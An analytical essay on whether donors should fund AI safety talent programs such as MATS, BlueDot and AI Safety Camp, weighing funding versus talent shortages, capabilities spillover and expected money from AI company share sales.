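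Whether the field lacks trained people affects how funders can add researchers, as an invented example shows. Suppose safety nonprofits can afford 100 researchers, and 130 qualified people want the jobs. Training ten more people still leaves 100 researchers at work, though employers can be slightly choosier. Paying for ten more jobs raises the number to 110. If the nonprofits can instead afford 150 researchers, 20 jobs are empty, so training ten more people adds ten researchers, and paying for more jobs adds none.

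Mowshowitz made an exception for leaders and managers, who he thought were scarce in charities, in startups and probably everywhere else. He would be interested in funding a strong program to train them. He accepted that the field needs some talent funnels but guessed that it already had enough, and he expected other donors to pay for talent anyway.

He thought people could reasonably disagree with him, because developing good people often does a lot of good. He was more enthusiastic about programs whose graduates find work outside the usual safety nonprofits, especially in government, because those graduates don't compete for the same donations. One of his favorites paid law professors small stipends to work on AI. Universities already covered most of the professors' costs, and might continue to after the stipends ended.

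In 2025 Mowshowitz was less skeptical. He thought employees of OpenAI and Anthropic would soon be able to sell shares and donate some of the money, so there might be much more funding by the time new people were ready to work. He also found it plausible that the leading AI companies would hire every strong safety candidate they could find. But he still suspected that talent development would get more than its ideal share of donations, and he valued it less because new people take time to become useful.

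Mowshowitz's own charity, Balsa Research, is a small example of an organization limited by a lack of money. Balsa, which wants to repeal a US shipping law, usually raises about $100,000 a year. It raised $280,000 in 2025, which allowed it to hire a full-time policy analyst. In the post that Mowshowitz published on December 1, 2026, Balsa asked for $650,000, enough to grow about as fast as it considers realistic over the next year. With more than that, something other than money would limit its growth, as may soon be true of many AI safety organizations.

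### Who would employ the new researchers

The argument is strongest for jobs that depend on donations. A researcher at Anthropic or Google DeepMind doesn't need a grant, and neither does a civil servant at the UK's AI Security Institute. If hundreds of BlueDot's graduates work at these three places, as BlueDot says, it is partly doing what Mowshowitz wanted talent funnels to do.

Kidd thinks employers want more people like those MATS trains. In an online exchange in late 2025, he wrote that a growing number of MATS mentors care mainly about whether fellows can do research, usually machine-learning experiments, and less about how well they understand AI safety strategy. Kidd was happy with this and wanted more safety researchers at Anthropic, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, and nonprofits that audit AI systems.

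But a company that badly needs safety researchers can pay to train them. A donor who pays instead may be saving one of the world's richest companies some recruitment costs. Anthropic staff already contribute by mentoring MATS fellows, but MATS still relies on large grants.

Mowshowitz treated the companies' demand for safety researchers as a reason to train more people, but he also advised donors to favor programs that are careful not to become talent funnels for the companies. These views can be consistent, though they seem to conflict. If the companies hire most of the strongest candidates, nonprofits and governments will need replacements, which makes programs that serve those employers more valuable.

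AI Safety Camp can be worth funding even in a field with too many job applicants, if its projects are valuable in themselves. Its part-time participants can contribute without anyone creating a job for them, and AI companies have little reason to pay for its conceptual research or its campaigns to stop AI development. The organizers would then need to show that the projects achieved something, which they can't do by listing where alumni work.

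The list also includes alumni jobs at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One of the organizers objects to supporting companies that build AGI, and a donor who agrees should probably count some of those jobs as failures.

### Managers and founders

Kidd largely agrees with Mowshowitz about managers. He has written that as organizations expand, they seem to need more people who help others do research, for example by managing a team. The hiring plans of MATS and BlueDot support this.

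Each of the three programs gives some people practice at managing, though none is mainly a school for managers. AI Safety Camp's project leads run a team for three months, MATS employs research managers, and its new founding track is for people who want to start organizations. Mowshowitz didn't mention any of this when he assessed the camp and MATS. This management practice is a better reply to him than the number of researchers the programs produce, though it would be stronger if they published how many people went on to manage others.

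Kidd has argued that the field undervalues founders and can't grow properly without them. He thinks a great founder would do more for the field by starting a research group or training program than by joining a large existing organization. Founders also create jobs for other people, which Mowshowitz thought were missing in 2024.

But new organizations also need money, a concern Mowshowitz raised about Atlas Computing, which tries to create organizations the field lacks. He thought this strategy made sense only for donors who expect the necessary funding to arrive, or who trust Atlas to choose its targets especially well. He was more open to programs that help found organizations than to those that train individuals, but wasn't convinced that the field needed more of either.

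A critic who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, raised a more serious objection in the exchange with Kidd. The critic pointed out that the most prominent founders to come out of AI safety include those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which are now racing to build more powerful AI. The critic expected young people urged to found something "in AI safety" to typically end up selling training environments to the big AI companies. Training environments are simulated tasks in which a model practices and gets rewarded for success, and they mostly make models more capable.

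The critic wasn't against new organizations, but thought founders in this field need an unusually good understanding of the problem, because a bad charity can continue for as long as donors like it, while a bad startup usually runs out of customers. The critic thought founders should either show this understanding by writing publicly or first work for a substantial time under someone who has it.

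Kidd replied that he knew of only two startups of this kind that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. The critic answered that the business had only recently become very profitable and offered to bet that many more would appear within one or two years. Kidd's count suggests that harmful startups are rare, but one very successful AI company could outweigh many small nonprofits. Kidd agreed that founders should publish their plans for discussion, which would help donors catch some bad ideas early.

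### Whether more people means better people

BlueDot's courses let thousands of people find out whether the work suits them, while Erwan also wants to recruit from much narrower groups, such as maths olympiad winners. The narrower approach is easier to defend under Mowshowitz's argument, because a field with plenty of applicants can still benefit from a few who are far better than the rest.

A large intake could also lower the field's standards. Kidd has argued that grantmakers and selective programs such as MATS can prevent this by rejecting weaker candidates. The critic from Lightcone doubted it, because people who have built their identity around belonging to the field don't simply leave when rejected. They learn what selectors look for or press for easier admission, as applicants to elite universities have done, which makes it harder to tell who is good.

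Kidd said he hadn't felt much pressure to lower standards at MATS. He noted that its acceptance rate had fallen steeply since 2022, while mentors' ratings and coding scores had risen. The critic didn't find the acceptance rate persuasive, because it would also fall if more people applied for the wrong reasons. The critic also suspected that ratings had risen because MATS had brought in mentors who cared mostly about coding and experiments.

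They disagreed most sharply about what fellows understand. The critic claimed that half of recent fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival, and Kidd said this was wrong. Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth MATS programs said that some people in the eighth seemed never to have thought much about the risk, though most were very concerned. That fellow guessed that quality had slipped a little overall, but also remembered more very weak participants in the fourth. None of this is systematic evidence. MATS could easily get better evidence by asking every fellow to write a short explanation of why AI might threaten human survival and having outsiders grade the answers without knowing which year they came from.

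Another mentor thought the program's structure encouraged shallow work. At a recent MATS poster session, most projects looked to this mentor like quick investigations, and few aimed at a deep understanding of how intelligence works. Fellows have to show results within about three months, so they have good reason to choose projects that look impressive on a résumé. For their next group, the mentor picked people who would be happy to sit and think for the whole program.

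The kind of researcher MATS mostly trains may also become less scarce. Kidd expects AI to replace or assist many of the people who run experiments on established research questions. He thinks mentors may then care more about strategic judgment, and that people with new theoretical ideas may become more useful once AI agents can test those ideas. If he is right, donors should give more weight to how quickly a program can change what it teaches, and less to how many experimenters it trained last year.

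### Whether programs feed capabilities research

Mowshowitz worried that talent programs might supply AI companies with capabilities researchers. Safety and capabilities research require many of the same skills, and someone who can train a model to be more honest can usually train one to write better code. Companies also pay far more than most nonprofits.

One defense, from an online forum, is that a program can still help even if some of its graduates go on to work on capabilities. If 10,000 people worked on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, adding 500 to each group would improve the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1.

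That test is too easy to pass. With the same starting numbers, a program that sent 900 people into capabilities and 100 into safety would also improve the ratio, to about 9.9 to 1, but few donors would want to fund such a program. The ratio is the right measure only if safety researchers mainly need to keep up with a growing industry. If the danger depends more on how soon very powerful AI arrives, the extra capabilities researchers do harm even if the ratio improves.

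Kidd's reply relies on the first view. He doesn't think it is good for the world that AI companies are doubling or tripling in size each year, but he thinks it is worse if the supply of safety researchers falls behind. He sees a race to reduce the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making an AI system safe. Companies are more likely to make their systems safe if that cost is lower.

The limited data suggest that few MATS alumni openly move to capabilities work. MATS's 2024 survey found 56 alumni working on alignment or control, and MATS knew of only three doing capabilities research. At that ratio, the harm would cancel out the benefit only if each capabilities researcher did about 19 times as much harm as each safety researcher did good. But alumni who had gone into capabilities may have been less willing to reply.

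A safety job title doesn't show whether someone's work is useful, either. The critic from Lightcone thought that safety staff at the leading companies are pressured to understate the risks, and that this had set back public understanding. The critic also doubted that their technical work had made much difference, since Kimi K2, a Chinese model, seemed about as well aligned as Anthropic's models. Kidd considered Anthropic's safety work valuable. A donor who agrees with the critic might see a MATS fellow who joins a company's safety team as a loss, while one who agrees with Kidd would count that fellow among the program's best results.

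### Money from the AI companies

Much of the money that Mowshowitz anticipated in 2025 is now close to becoming available. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund, and that its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. At that price, the fund's shares would be worth about $75 billion. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

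The timing suits programs that are training people now. A MATS fellow who starts in January 2027 and gets an extension will finish between October 2027 and April 2028, when employees will have had at least several months to sell shares and donate. This weakens Mowshowitz's point about delay, because people who start training only after the money arrives will finish too late to help spend the first donations.

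Stan (2026) reported in September, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public, and it covers giving to every cause. Pollard found that charities in fields from global health to animal welfare were hoping for a share, and it isn't clear what the newly rich employees want to support.

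If 1% of Berger's figure went to AI safety, and each new job cost $300,000 a year including overheads, the money would pay for about 1,300 people. Kidd estimates that the whole field has 2,000 to 4,000 people. The 1% and the $300,000 are invented, but they illustrate how quickly a field that lacked money in 2024 could come to lack people, especially people able to manage so many newcomers.

More money also strengthens another part of Mowshowitz's argument. If new donors want to expand the field, they may well fund MATS and BlueDot, since both are large and easy to find. An ordinary donor's gift would then matter less to these programs, even though trained people had become more valuable. AI Safety Camp is less likely to receive this money, because donors who made their money at an AI company may not want to pay for campaigns against building AI.

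Donors often wait for one another in this way. Lightcone Commons, a donation platform that Mowshowitz featured in his December 2026 post, tries to reduce the problem by splitting a project's cost among the donors who want to fund it, in proportion to what each is giving in that round. For a $400,000 grant, a donor giving $3 million in the round would pay $300,000 and one giving $1 million would pay $100,000. This makes it cheaper for each donor to support a popular program, but a donor who hopes that others will pay for all of it can still decline to take part.

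The new money could also disappear. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen of Manifund reports asking several people with relevant knowledge how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One thought the chance was "not that low" and would have guessed above Claude's estimate of 10%. Chen suspects that existing funders are also heavily exposed to such a fall, including Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and his stake was expected to be worth billions at the listing, according to a New York Times article excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026).

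A crash would probably reduce both donations and the companies' own hiring, so people who had just finished training would have fewer places to work. One of the people Chen consulted suggested that this might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had slowed down. That may be true for the field as a whole, but it would do little to help someone who had left a secure career to join it.
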